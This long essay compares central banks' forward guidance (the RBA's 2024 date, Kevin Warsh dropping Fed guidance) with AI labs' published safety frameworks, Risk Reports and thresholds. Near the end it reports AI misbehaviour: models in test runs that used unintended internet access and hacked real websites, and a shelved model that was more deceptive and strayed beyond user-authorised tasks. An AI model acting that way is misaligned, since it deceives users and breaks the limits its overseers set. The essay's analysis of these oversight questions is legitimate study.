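The Reserve Bank of Australia, like Canada's central bank, said during the pandemic that its rate would stay low until the economy met certain conditions. It repeatedly said it did not expect this before 2024. It raised its rate in May 2022 and, after heavy criticism, gave up dated guidance. In June 2026, the US Federal Reserve's new chair, Kevin Warsh, dropped guidance from its policy statement without any such embarrassment to prompt him. He had long thought that guidance did more harm than good. The Reserve Bank of Australia still sometimes indicates the likely direction of its next moves, and Warsh's colleagues still publish their own rate projections.

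### How Australia came to name a year

In March 2020 the Reserve Bank cut its main interest rate, the cash rate, to 0.25%, which left almost no room for further cuts. It said it would not raise the rate until the country was making progress towards full employment and the Bank was confident that inflation would stay within its target range of 2% to 3%. It also set a target of about 0.25% for the yield on three-year government bonds, and bought bonds when the yield rose too far above that. A yield that low makes sense only if the cash rate stays low for most of the three years, so the target reinforced the guidance.

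The three-year yield fell by 24 basis points that day, to 0.34%. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* acknowledges that the RBA cannot say how much of this fall the guidance caused, because it announced the yield target and cheap three-year loans to banks at the same time.

Over the next year the bank became more specific about timing, and then less so:

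| Date | What the Reserve Bank said about timing |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The rate would probably stay where it was "for some years, but not forever" |
| November 2020 | The board did not foresee a rise "for at least three years" |
| February 2021 | It did not expect to meet its conditions "until 2024 at the earliest" |
| July 2021 | In its "central scenario", it would not meet them before 2024 |
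| November 2021 | No rise until 2024 was "still entirely possible", but so was an earlier one |
| December 2021 | No date, but the board was "prepared to be patient" |
| May 2022 | It raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point |

The bank said it "will not" raise the rate until inflation was sustainably within the target range, and 2024 was only its forecast of when that would happen. In May 2022 the board judged that the economy had met the condition, so strictly the bank kept its commitment but got its forecast wrong. Many Australians still thought it had broken a promise.

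### Why people heard a promise

They had some good reasons. The date, 2024, was easier to understand and remember than the condition, which required inflation to be "sustainably" within the range. The bank tried to explain what that meant by talking about wages. In March 2021 the governor, Philip Lowe, said wages would probably need to grow by more than 3% a year, and many commentators concluded that the bank had a wage target.

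The wording also overstated the bank's confidence. If 2024 was the central forecast, an earlier rise should have been a real possibility, but "at the earliest" sounds as if the bank had ruled it out. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, its statements covered the central scenario and anything worse, and it did not say publicly what it would do if the economy did better. The July 2021 wording was more accurate, but by then the bank had been repeating the stronger version for months.

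From October 2020, the yield target applied to a bond that matured in April 2024. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the Yield Target* says the bank bought about A$36 billion of bonds to support the target. In March 2021, Lowe said the bank was not considering removing it. Someone who saw the bank spend billions to hold down an interest rate until April 2024 could reasonably infer that it had made up its mind.

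Officials tried to correct the impression. In February 2021 a journalist asked Lowe whether a "3 to 4 year pledge" was too good to be true, and Lowe replied, "I haven't pledged anything". In May the deputy governor, Guy Debelle, said in a lecture that the state of the economy mattered, not the calendar. But the date was in the bank's official policy statements, which have a far larger audience than lectures.

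The board also considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but it worried that this would make the policy less effective and "muddy" the message that the board would support the economy.

The guidance worked by persuading people that rates would stay low. The policy benefited while people misread the guidance as a promise, so the bank had little reason to correct them prominently. An AI lab that benefits when people take its safety plans as promises has the same incentive.

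Traders were harder to persuade than the public. By about February 2021, prices in the swap market, where traders bet on future cash rates, implied some chance of a rise before 2024, while households kept hearing "2024". Fixed-rate loans, which locked in a low rate, reached nearly 45% of new home lending, but borrowers on variable rates who had trusted the date had no protection against an earlier rise.

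### A disorderly exit

The yield target collapsed over two days in October 2021. Yields had been rising around the world, and on 27 October new figures showed Australian inflation at 3%. The bank usually announced its bond purchases at 11:15 am. That Thursday and Friday, it announced no purchases of the target bond, and traders took its silence as a sign that the target was finished. The bond's yield rose from 0.24% on Thursday morning to 0.77% at Friday's close. Lowe later said the bank could either wait for the board or "defend a target that was losing credibility" in a thin market. The board dropped the target on 2 November.

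The Reserve Bank of Australia calls the exit "disorderly" and accepts that it damaged the bank's reputation. Trading in three-year bonds became more expensive, and the related futures market worked badly for a while. The wider damage was probably small. Between the inflation release and the end of the target, the target bond's yield rose by about 40 basis points, but three-year swap rates, which affect what banks and companies pay to borrow, had already risen and barely moved. By the end, the bank was holding down little more than the yield on one bond. It expected its purchases for the target to cost it A$1 billion to A$2 billion, less than its other emergency programmes.

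A second programme ended much more smoothly, even though it was nearly eight times as large. The bank bought A$281 billion of bonds without targeting any particular yield. It committed to purchases only in short phases and explained before each decision what it would consider. By contrast, it had said that it would end the yield target before raising the cash rate, but never that it might abandon the target before the bond matured. Stopping purchases is easier than abandoning a price target, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, it suggests that a publisher should say at the outset how it might withdraw a statement, which is easy to do before anyone relies on it.

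### What Australia changed

Politicians and economists were already pressing the bank by the time it finished its reviews. CEDA's *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022) reports that attacks on the bank's credibility strengthened calls for an independent inquiry. The government announced one in July 2022, and the RBA Review (2023) describes it as the first independent and comprehensive review since the 1990s. In December 2022 a parliamentary committee found that the bank had communicated its guidance poorly, according to Business News' *RBA must learn from pandemic errors* (2022). High inflation would have drawn criticism of the bank anyway, so the broken date doesn't explain all of it.

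The bank now gives less guidance about interest rates, and over a shorter horizon. Any guidance will normally be in words, without dates, and will refer to inflation and unemployment rather than their causes, such as wages. The bank still publishes economic forecasts, with their main risks and the cash rate path they assume. But it does not publish a forecast of its own rate, and it mostly leaves traders to work out the timing of rate changes. It would consider stronger guidance again if rates returned to near zero, though it would be cautious about naming a date.

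Vaguer guidance has critics too. In The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022), Dr Jackson stressed that households and businesses need reliable information to make financial decisions. The Reserve Bank of Australia reported in late 2022 that markets had anticipated its recent moves fairly well. This is only mildly reassuring, because rates had been rising steadily for months and the direction of the next move was not hard to guess.

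### Warsh's case against publishing

The Federal Reserve's best-known projections appear in the dot plot, a chart it has published four times a year since 2012. Each anonymous dot shows one official's view of the appropriate interest rate at a future date. All 19 officials on the Fed's policy committee can submit dots, including those without a vote.

Warsh's main objection, which he made at the April 2026 Senate hearing on his nomination, was that officials tell the world their forecasts and then "hold on to those forecasts longer than they should" (Pringle, 2026, *Wall Street won't like it*). Axios (2026) reported that Warsh blamed this habit for policy errors, including the Federal Reserve's response to the last surge in inflation. He wanted officials to make decisions in the meeting, after a real argument, instead of signalling them weeks ahead.

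Warsh also argued at the June press conference that market prices are probably a central banker's most important source of information, but that the bank learns little from them if traders are only "reflecting back what we've said" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). Morris, Shin and Tong had the same worry in 2006, and Ehrmann and colleagues' model of traders shows how this could happen.

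The objection did not cover every kind of advance notice. According to Treasury & Risk's *Warsh promises independent but dodges questions on rates* (2026), Warsh told the senators that the Federal Reserve must signal any reduction in its bond holdings well ahead of time. But the objection also extended beyond interest rates. When a senator asked in writing about the risk of a global recession, Warsh (2026) replied only that the Federal Reserve should not generally offer forward guidance "as currently practiced". A recession forecast describes the economy rather than the bank's plans, so withholding one has little to do with avoiding policy commitments.

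### Does a published forecast bind its author?

Australia's experience partly supports Warsh. Officials could have dropped the yield target in mid-2021, when the bond's yield was at or below it and nobody would have lost much. Senior staff discussed this in July and saw that dropping it early would avoid a forced exit later. They also knew that shortening or removing the date would undermine the target, so the date and the target each made the other harder to withdraw.

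But the Reserve Bank was bound mostly by its yield target, which it had backed with money. It also had legitimate reasons to wait, since new Covid outbreaks were closing parts of the country and inflation was still expected to stay low. Other central banks were also slow to foresee the inflation, including some with no yield target to defend.

The Federal Reserve's experience in 2026 is evidence against Warsh's argument. In March, officials expected inflation of 2.7% at the end of the year. By June they expected 3.6%, and half of those who submitted rate projections thought they would need to raise rates, when the debate had recently been about how soon to cut them. Between June and September the median projection for the end of 2027 rose from 3.6% to 4.1%. Officials had abandoned their published forecasts within months. But war with Iran had pushed up oil prices, and an obvious shock lets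 forecasters change their minds without embarrassment. Warsh's argument is more plausible when the evidence builds up slowly and officials can explain away each month's figures.

Warsh also weakened the argument in June when he joked that his colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil, "with the big erasers", and did not feel bound by them. If they don't feel bound by the dots, the dots can't harm policy as much as he had told the senators.

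A forecaster may cling to a forecast because they are attached to the idea, because they fear looking foolish, or because they fear upsetting people who have made plans around it. Keeping forecasts private can fix only the last two problems, which come from having an audience. Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, thinks those two problems were serious at the Federal Reserve, where officials were "becoming cornered by their publicly released forecasts", but calls Warsh's handling of the change "a masterclass in poor management".

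### The missing dot

On 17 June 2026 the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate at 3.5% to 3.75%. Rugaber (2026), in *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance*, reports that the policy statement shrank from 341 words in April to 132. Warsh said that the committee had agreed to leave out guidance, some members because they thought it unsuitable at that moment and others because they thought the Federal Reserve shouldn't give it at all.

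Warsh encouraged colleagues to submit dots but withheld his own. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reports that nine of the other 18 officials expected a higher rate at the end of 2026, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. With an even number of dots, the median lies halfway between the middle two, which were 3.625%, the middle of the existing range, and 3.875%, one quarter-point rise. The median was therefore 3.75%, which the Federal Reserve published as 3.8% and which matched no official's dot. Warsh's dot would have shown readers which way the committee leaned, because a dot for no change would have made the median about 3.6% and a dot for a rise would have made it about 3.9%.

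When an official withholds a forecast, people also guess at the motive. Donald Trump had expected rate cuts when he chose Warsh, but half of the published dots pointed to rises. Publishing a dot would have put Warsh at odds with either the president or many colleagues. Warsh had criticised the dots for years, so the objection was probably sincere, but withholding a dot also avoided that conflict. A lab that stopped publishing risk estimates just as its models became more dangerous would face the same suspicion, however good its reasons.

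### How markets reacted

According to Rugaber, the yield on two-year US government bonds rose from 4.05% before the June meeting to 4.16% the next day. The ten-year yield rose from 4.43% to 4.49% and then fell back. The S&P 500 share index dropped 1.2% on the day of the meeting.

Traders may have been reacting more to what the Federal Reserve published that day than to what it left out, so it would be a mistake to attribute these figures to its silence. Bloomberg's *Fed’s Warsh Signals Revamp, But Offers Little Substance on Rates* (2026) linked the move in yields to the other officials' projections, which markets "took to heart". Two-year yields follow expected interest rates, and nine officials had just said they expected a rise. The committee had also raised its inflation forecast and vowed to bring inflation down.

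Economists mostly expected the drawbacks to appear later. George Pearkes of Bespoke Investment Group told Rugaber that guidance had kept volatility and borrowing costs down, and that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without it. Aditya Bhave of Bank of America expected no immediate consequences but thought volatility could rise before a close decision. Others doubted that guidance calms markets. Pringle mentions Mohamed El-Erian, a former head of the investment firm Pimco, who had observed investors trading rapidly on every hint from officials.

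Past Federal Reserve chairs believed that when traders can foresee the Fed's moves, long-term rates adjust early and policy works faster. Saphir reports that current officials also believe openness makes policy more effective, though they concede that the dots don't show how each official's view of rates depends on their view of the economy.

David Andolfatto, an economist at the University of Miami, took a middle position. He was glad to see guidance go but wanted a contingency plan in its place, because "trust me, we'll keep inflation at target" is not enough. Warsh moved partway towards this in August, at the Federal Reserve's annual symposium in Jackson Hole. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) for September repeats the standard set there, that officials must be confident inflation is moving to 2% "clearly and at sufficient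 speed". Warsh called this a commitment to a discipline, "not to a decision". It looks much like guidance tied to an economic condition, but without a numerical threshold.

In September the committee decided that inflation had not met the standard and unanimously raised the rate to between 3.75% and 4%. Volkova (2026) reported that day, in *Federal Open Market Committee press conference*, that markets had overwhelmingly expected this. So traders could predict a rise without the chair's guidance, although they still had the June dots and the Jackson Hole speech to help them.

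Researchers could measure the effect properly by using the method of Ehrmann and colleagues to compare how strongly bond yields reacted to economic surprises before and after June. They would need to allow for the oil shock and for inflation of about 3.6%, perhaps by making the same comparison in a country that had similar price pressures but kept its guidance. Surveys of professional forecasters could show whether disagreement grew. The starting date would still be unclear, because traders had known Warsh's intentions since at least April. A modest effect would also be hard to detect, because only a few inflation and employment reports are published in a few months.

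### Where readers looked instead

In June, Pearkes predicted that the other 18 officials would get more attention because they give frequent speeches, which traders would search for clues. Commentators' habits over the following months suggest that this happened. In September, Warsh again withheld his dot but read out the medians of everyone else's. The median rate for the end of 2026 was 4.1%, which implied one more quarter-point rise.

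The committee then voted ten to two in October to leave the rate unchanged. Claudia Sahm, an economist who follows the Federal Reserve closely, had advised readers in August to rely on the minutes of its meetings and ignore the press conferences. In early November, in *Interrogating confusion at the Fed*, Sahm (2026) advised them to ignore the minutes too, and to follow John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, for the committee's view. Later that month Christopher Waller, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, openly backed a possible quarter-point rise in December and did not rule out a larger one, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026).

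Ending forward guidance has a real drawback, though nobody can yet measure it. When the chair stops giving guidance, traders try to predict the committee's decisions from whatever public signals remain. Those may be less precise, and in the Morris–Shin model a noisy enough public signal can be worse than none. Similarly, if an AI lab stops publishing its own estimates, its rivals and regulators will look to remarks by its employees and to outside forecasters, who may know less.

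It also means that the Federal Reserve has not really tested Warsh's second argument, because traders who follow the dots are still repeating the committee's own projections back to it, minus one member's.

In June Warsh appointed a task force to review the Federal Reserve's communications, including the dots, minutes and press conferences. According to *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* (Halaschak, 2026), it was one of five such groups, whose members range from academics to chief executives. Warsh hoped that most of the groups would finish by the end of 2026 and expected some changes to the projections. He can cut back press conferences on his own, but he needs the committee's agreement to change the dots. Without it, the Federal Reserve will keep publishing projections that he considers unhelpful.

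## Safety frameworks at Anthropic and other labs

Anthropic adopted its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Until February 2026, Anthropic told the public in this policy that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The statement was conditional, but Anthropic had let people take it as a promise, as the Reserve Bank of Australia had done with its 2024 date.

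A safety framework combines a conditional forecast with a plan. When a lab names an AI ability that would call for stronger safeguards, it indicates where it expects serious danger to begin. Central banks similarly tied interest-rate guidance to unemployment, but the unemployment rate is public, and outsiders cannot look up a model's abilities in the same way.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic built the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before going further. ASL-3 required strong defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run the model. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely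 undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood models that capable.

Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Williams and Freund quote this description in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which gives their own views on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation. The policy implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

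A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made an exception to the company's commitment to pause. In the first version, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened it in version 2.0, in October 2024, to say that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. The commitment to pause therefore depended on what rivals did, which many readers missed.

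Version 2.0 also required Anthropic's staff to make a positive case that a model was still well below each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that a fixed list of tests could miss new risks or flag harmless models. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that under the first version it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These lapses were small, and they could be identified only because the policy made specific commitments.

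### The grey zone

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of the model contributing to chemical and biological weapons was low. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for those weapons.

Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly. A model that passes knows a lot of biology, but making a weapon also takes practical skill, and only slow laboratory trials can show whether a model helps people gain it. In one such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), help from AI models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and labs had released stronger ones by the time the results came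 out. Anthropic gives this delay as one reason its own evidence remains ambiguous.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls this the grey zone, where a lab can't make a good case that risk is low or a broadly convincing case that it is high. More than nine months after the ASL-3 decision, he wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The grey zone undermined one of the policy's main purposes. Anthropic had hoped that at each threshold it would publicly strengthen its own safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, it paid for stronger safeguards but had little evidence to persuade anyone. Its private signal was imprecise, and publishing it could not make it more precise. The announcement also reduced wide uncertainty to "on" or "off", so a rival could easily conclude that Anthropic had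 found more danger than it had.

Anthropic also changed the standard just before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees skilled enough to steal a model's weights. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of ordinary users getting past a model's filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly increase that danger. The argument is sensible but would have been more convincing a year earlier. Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about whether the standard required something achievable but not very ambitious, or something ambitious but out of reach.

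### Pressure to find a threshold uncrossed

Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and in February 2026 he described how Anthropic's policy had started to distort the company's judgement. The next thresholds were generally understood to require security against government-backed attacks. The research organisation RAND had described the highest security level it defined, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. If the company declared that a model had reached one, it would have to pause or slow down, perhaps for years, while its rivals carried on.

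Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked these abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wished the pressure weren't there. Williams and Freund also report this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the change.

Such pressure can make an announcement less informative even if nobody lies. Suppose a lab's experts honestly estimate the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, and every estimate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If declaring a crossing has little consequence for the lab, it might do so whenever the estimate is above 20%, so "not crossed" implies a probability of 10% on average. If a declaration means a long pause, the lab might wait until the estimate is above 80%, and "not crossed" then implies 40% on average. Readers who don't know which rule the lab follows can't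 tell which average applies.

Warsh feared that central bankers would cling to their published forecasts, but at Anthropic, a commitment attached to a forecast discouraged the company from making the forecast at all.

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it was to pin these judgements down. Anthropic has repeatedly reworded it:

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
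| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but explicitly about AI's overall abilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further |

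Doubling the pace is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that. The July version also excludes the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles cancel out the speedup. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

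Each revision has a defensible reason, but one conveniently removed a threshold when Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a full case for how it had dealt with the danger of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for a year, so Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for the change.

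### What version 3.0 changed

Karnofsky thought the old policy combined three jobs: recommending what would make AI safe worldwide, assessing risk in public, and forcing Anthropic to improve its safeguards. Version 3.0 gives each job its own document or section, and separates Anthropic's forecasts, targets and commitments more clearly than before.

A table now lists Anthropic's plans for each capability threshold beside its recommendations for the industry. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably require security that can stop many government-backed thieves. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

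Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. Under the new one, it begins with weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if it has strong evidence that rivals are doing the same, or if it has a clear lead. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant.

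The starting position matters in a stag hunt, where each lab would be careful if it expected the others to be. Two labs with the old policy would both start out careful and have no reason to stop, whereas two labs with the new policy could each wait for strong evidence of the other's caution and never see any. Karnofsky rejects the stag hunt premise because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, so Anthropic's caution would not have held them back. If he is right, the old policy would not have led to the better outcome in practice. Anthropic also made clear in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

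Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals and not hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its progress. One goal, recorded in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build a system that finds jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence" in meeting it. It completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September, and reported its success on 19 October.

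Stating a confidence level makes a target more useful. A lab that says it is moderately confident about twenty goals and meets all twenty has probably chosen easy ones. Anthropic's record is too short for that test, and its goals vary in difficulty. One of the two goals it completed by April was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than making them work. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

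Karnofsky defends modest targets by saying that he runs five kilometres faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. But the Roadmap has no equivalent of the old threat of a pause, and he accepts that it is an open question whether embarrassment will motivate the company as well as that threat did.

### Inside a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also has to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed in public.

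The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's models as of 15 July. It mainly assesses the present danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misalignment considers how today's models might corrupt later ones, but it doesn't forecast how risky the later ones will be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, would have liked such forecasts. In his long review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he says the report is 186 pages long and accepts that adding more has a downside.

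Anthropic states its main conclusions about misalignment in words rather than numbers. It argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if such misalignment exists. These claims pointed to a very low risk, but Anthropic rated the risk "low" because the company had become less certain. Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change.

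Anthropic's verbal ratings show the risk rising, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold. In February Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low". In an April update on a new model, Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it rated the risk from misalignment "low". The report is more exact about models' abilities. Mowshowitz notes that on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, the internal Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

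Anthropic may redact material to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, protect the public or preserve privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it tries to give a brief reason. In the February edition, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including its title.

The policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request a review. It did not request one for the August edition, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

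Anthropic has sought reviews anyway, on varying terms. METR's staff reviewed the misalignment section using only the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes but kept their conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens such a review, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid a veto. For the formal reviews in its policy, Anthropic promises that reviewers can publish any criticism that doesn't disclose confidential information.

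Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection to the August report, that Anthropic may not know what its models are doing. The report argues in part that monitoring would catch a seriously misbehaving model. But in 141,006 test runs, models had open internet access that Anthropic hadn't intended, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. Anthropic also tries to rule out eight specific dangers, and Mowshowitz doubts that this rules out dangers not on the list.

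### The frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Like Anthropic's early policy, the framework links specific capabilities to specific stages at which work must wait for safeguards. OpenAI's own clause allowing it to relax its requirements if rivals have lax safeguards is in the main text.

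Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. It defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, and uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said adopting them might depend on whether other organisations did too. Anthropic made much the same change a year later. Anthropic's change seems to have attracted more anger, probably because more people believed the company had promised to act even if others did not.

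OpenAI has been in the grey zone too. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A year later it slowed the release of another model because it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities. Both companies chose caution in these cases when they were unsure of the risk. But they could still sell the products with extra filters or after a delay, so the cases are weak evidence of what a lab would do if the precaution meant stopping for years.

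All three companies have now told each other that their restraint depends on what the others do. This is honest and may help a government argue for common rules, but it also means each lab knows the others might show less restraint.

The labs differ most in how much they explain their reasoning. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other leading developer explained its reasons for proceeding in the structured way that Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Those reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

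### Gains and objections

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks, and some companies also copied Anthropic's filters for questions about biological weapons. Other companies might have written such frameworks anyway, since governments were pressing AI companies for safety plans around the same time.

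The best evidence that the policy changed conduct comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky believes the company would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks about biological weapons without a very similar policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and having a public goal ended arguments about whether it mattered. Publication also had an effect, because when staff proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report. Karnofsky is sympathetic to the policy but frank about its drawbacks. He is unsure that the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, and he worries that guarding model weights distracted the company from duller parts of security.

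The defences also had a large gap, because the bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Outsiders know this because Anthropic disclosed it in the August Risk Report. Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be worthwhile, but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose.

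Critics of version 3.0 object most strongly that Anthropic broke people's trust. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct people who believed this. Karnofsky partly agrees. He writes that it was easy to think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast" (the image behind the economists' term "Odyssean guidance"), and that the company was responsible for this impression. But he argues that the escape clause had always existed, and that changing the policy openly was better than dropping it at the last moment.

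Williams and Freund reach a similar view by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, losing ground to less careful developers. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they prefer. This is a good argument for the change, but it doesn't excuse the two years in which Anthropic benefited from a misunderstanding. As a result, some readers will trust its later promises less. Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement criticising the severe risks of the company's AI development.

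A pause would also have conveyed the danger in a way that a report cannot. Williams and Freund argue that a company shows it takes the danger seriously when it gives up revenue, and that it will not cause the same alarm if it calls the risk unacceptable but releases the model anyway. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. They disagree about how people would react to a pause, and that reaction could change quickly after a serious accident.

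Another objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses the redactions. The company replies that few organisations are both expert and independent enough to review it, and that it is experimenting. METR's critical reviews of the February and August reports support this reply to some extent, because they show that Anthropic has not simply bought approval. But for now Anthropic can decide how much evidence the public sees.

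Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything like Risk Reports. Karnofsky thinks a company that made such promises only to look good would drop them as soon as they became burdensome, so little would be lost. This argument gives too little weight to companies that mean their promises but are under pressure from investors. Anthropic's example could matter a lot to them because it is the lab best known for safety.

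Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. Mowshowitz is harder to satisfy on thresholds. He expects Anthropic or another leading lab to move a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He wants labs to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing "should not count", because people rushing to release a product can always find a reason why it shouldn't.

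Karnofsky answers that rigid rules encourage staff to follow the wording and neglect the purpose. He may be right, but flexibility can leave rivals and regulators without a commitment they can plan around. If Mowshowitz's prediction is correct, a threshold is a forecast of how the lab's managers will feel when a model reaches it.

### Whether published standards changed decisions

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

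The decision left OpenAI without a flagship product for several weeks, until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its standards did affect what it released. It is less clear that its published standards were the reason. The thresholds in its 2025 framework concern a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior. A company could also shelve a deceptive product simply because customers would hate it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

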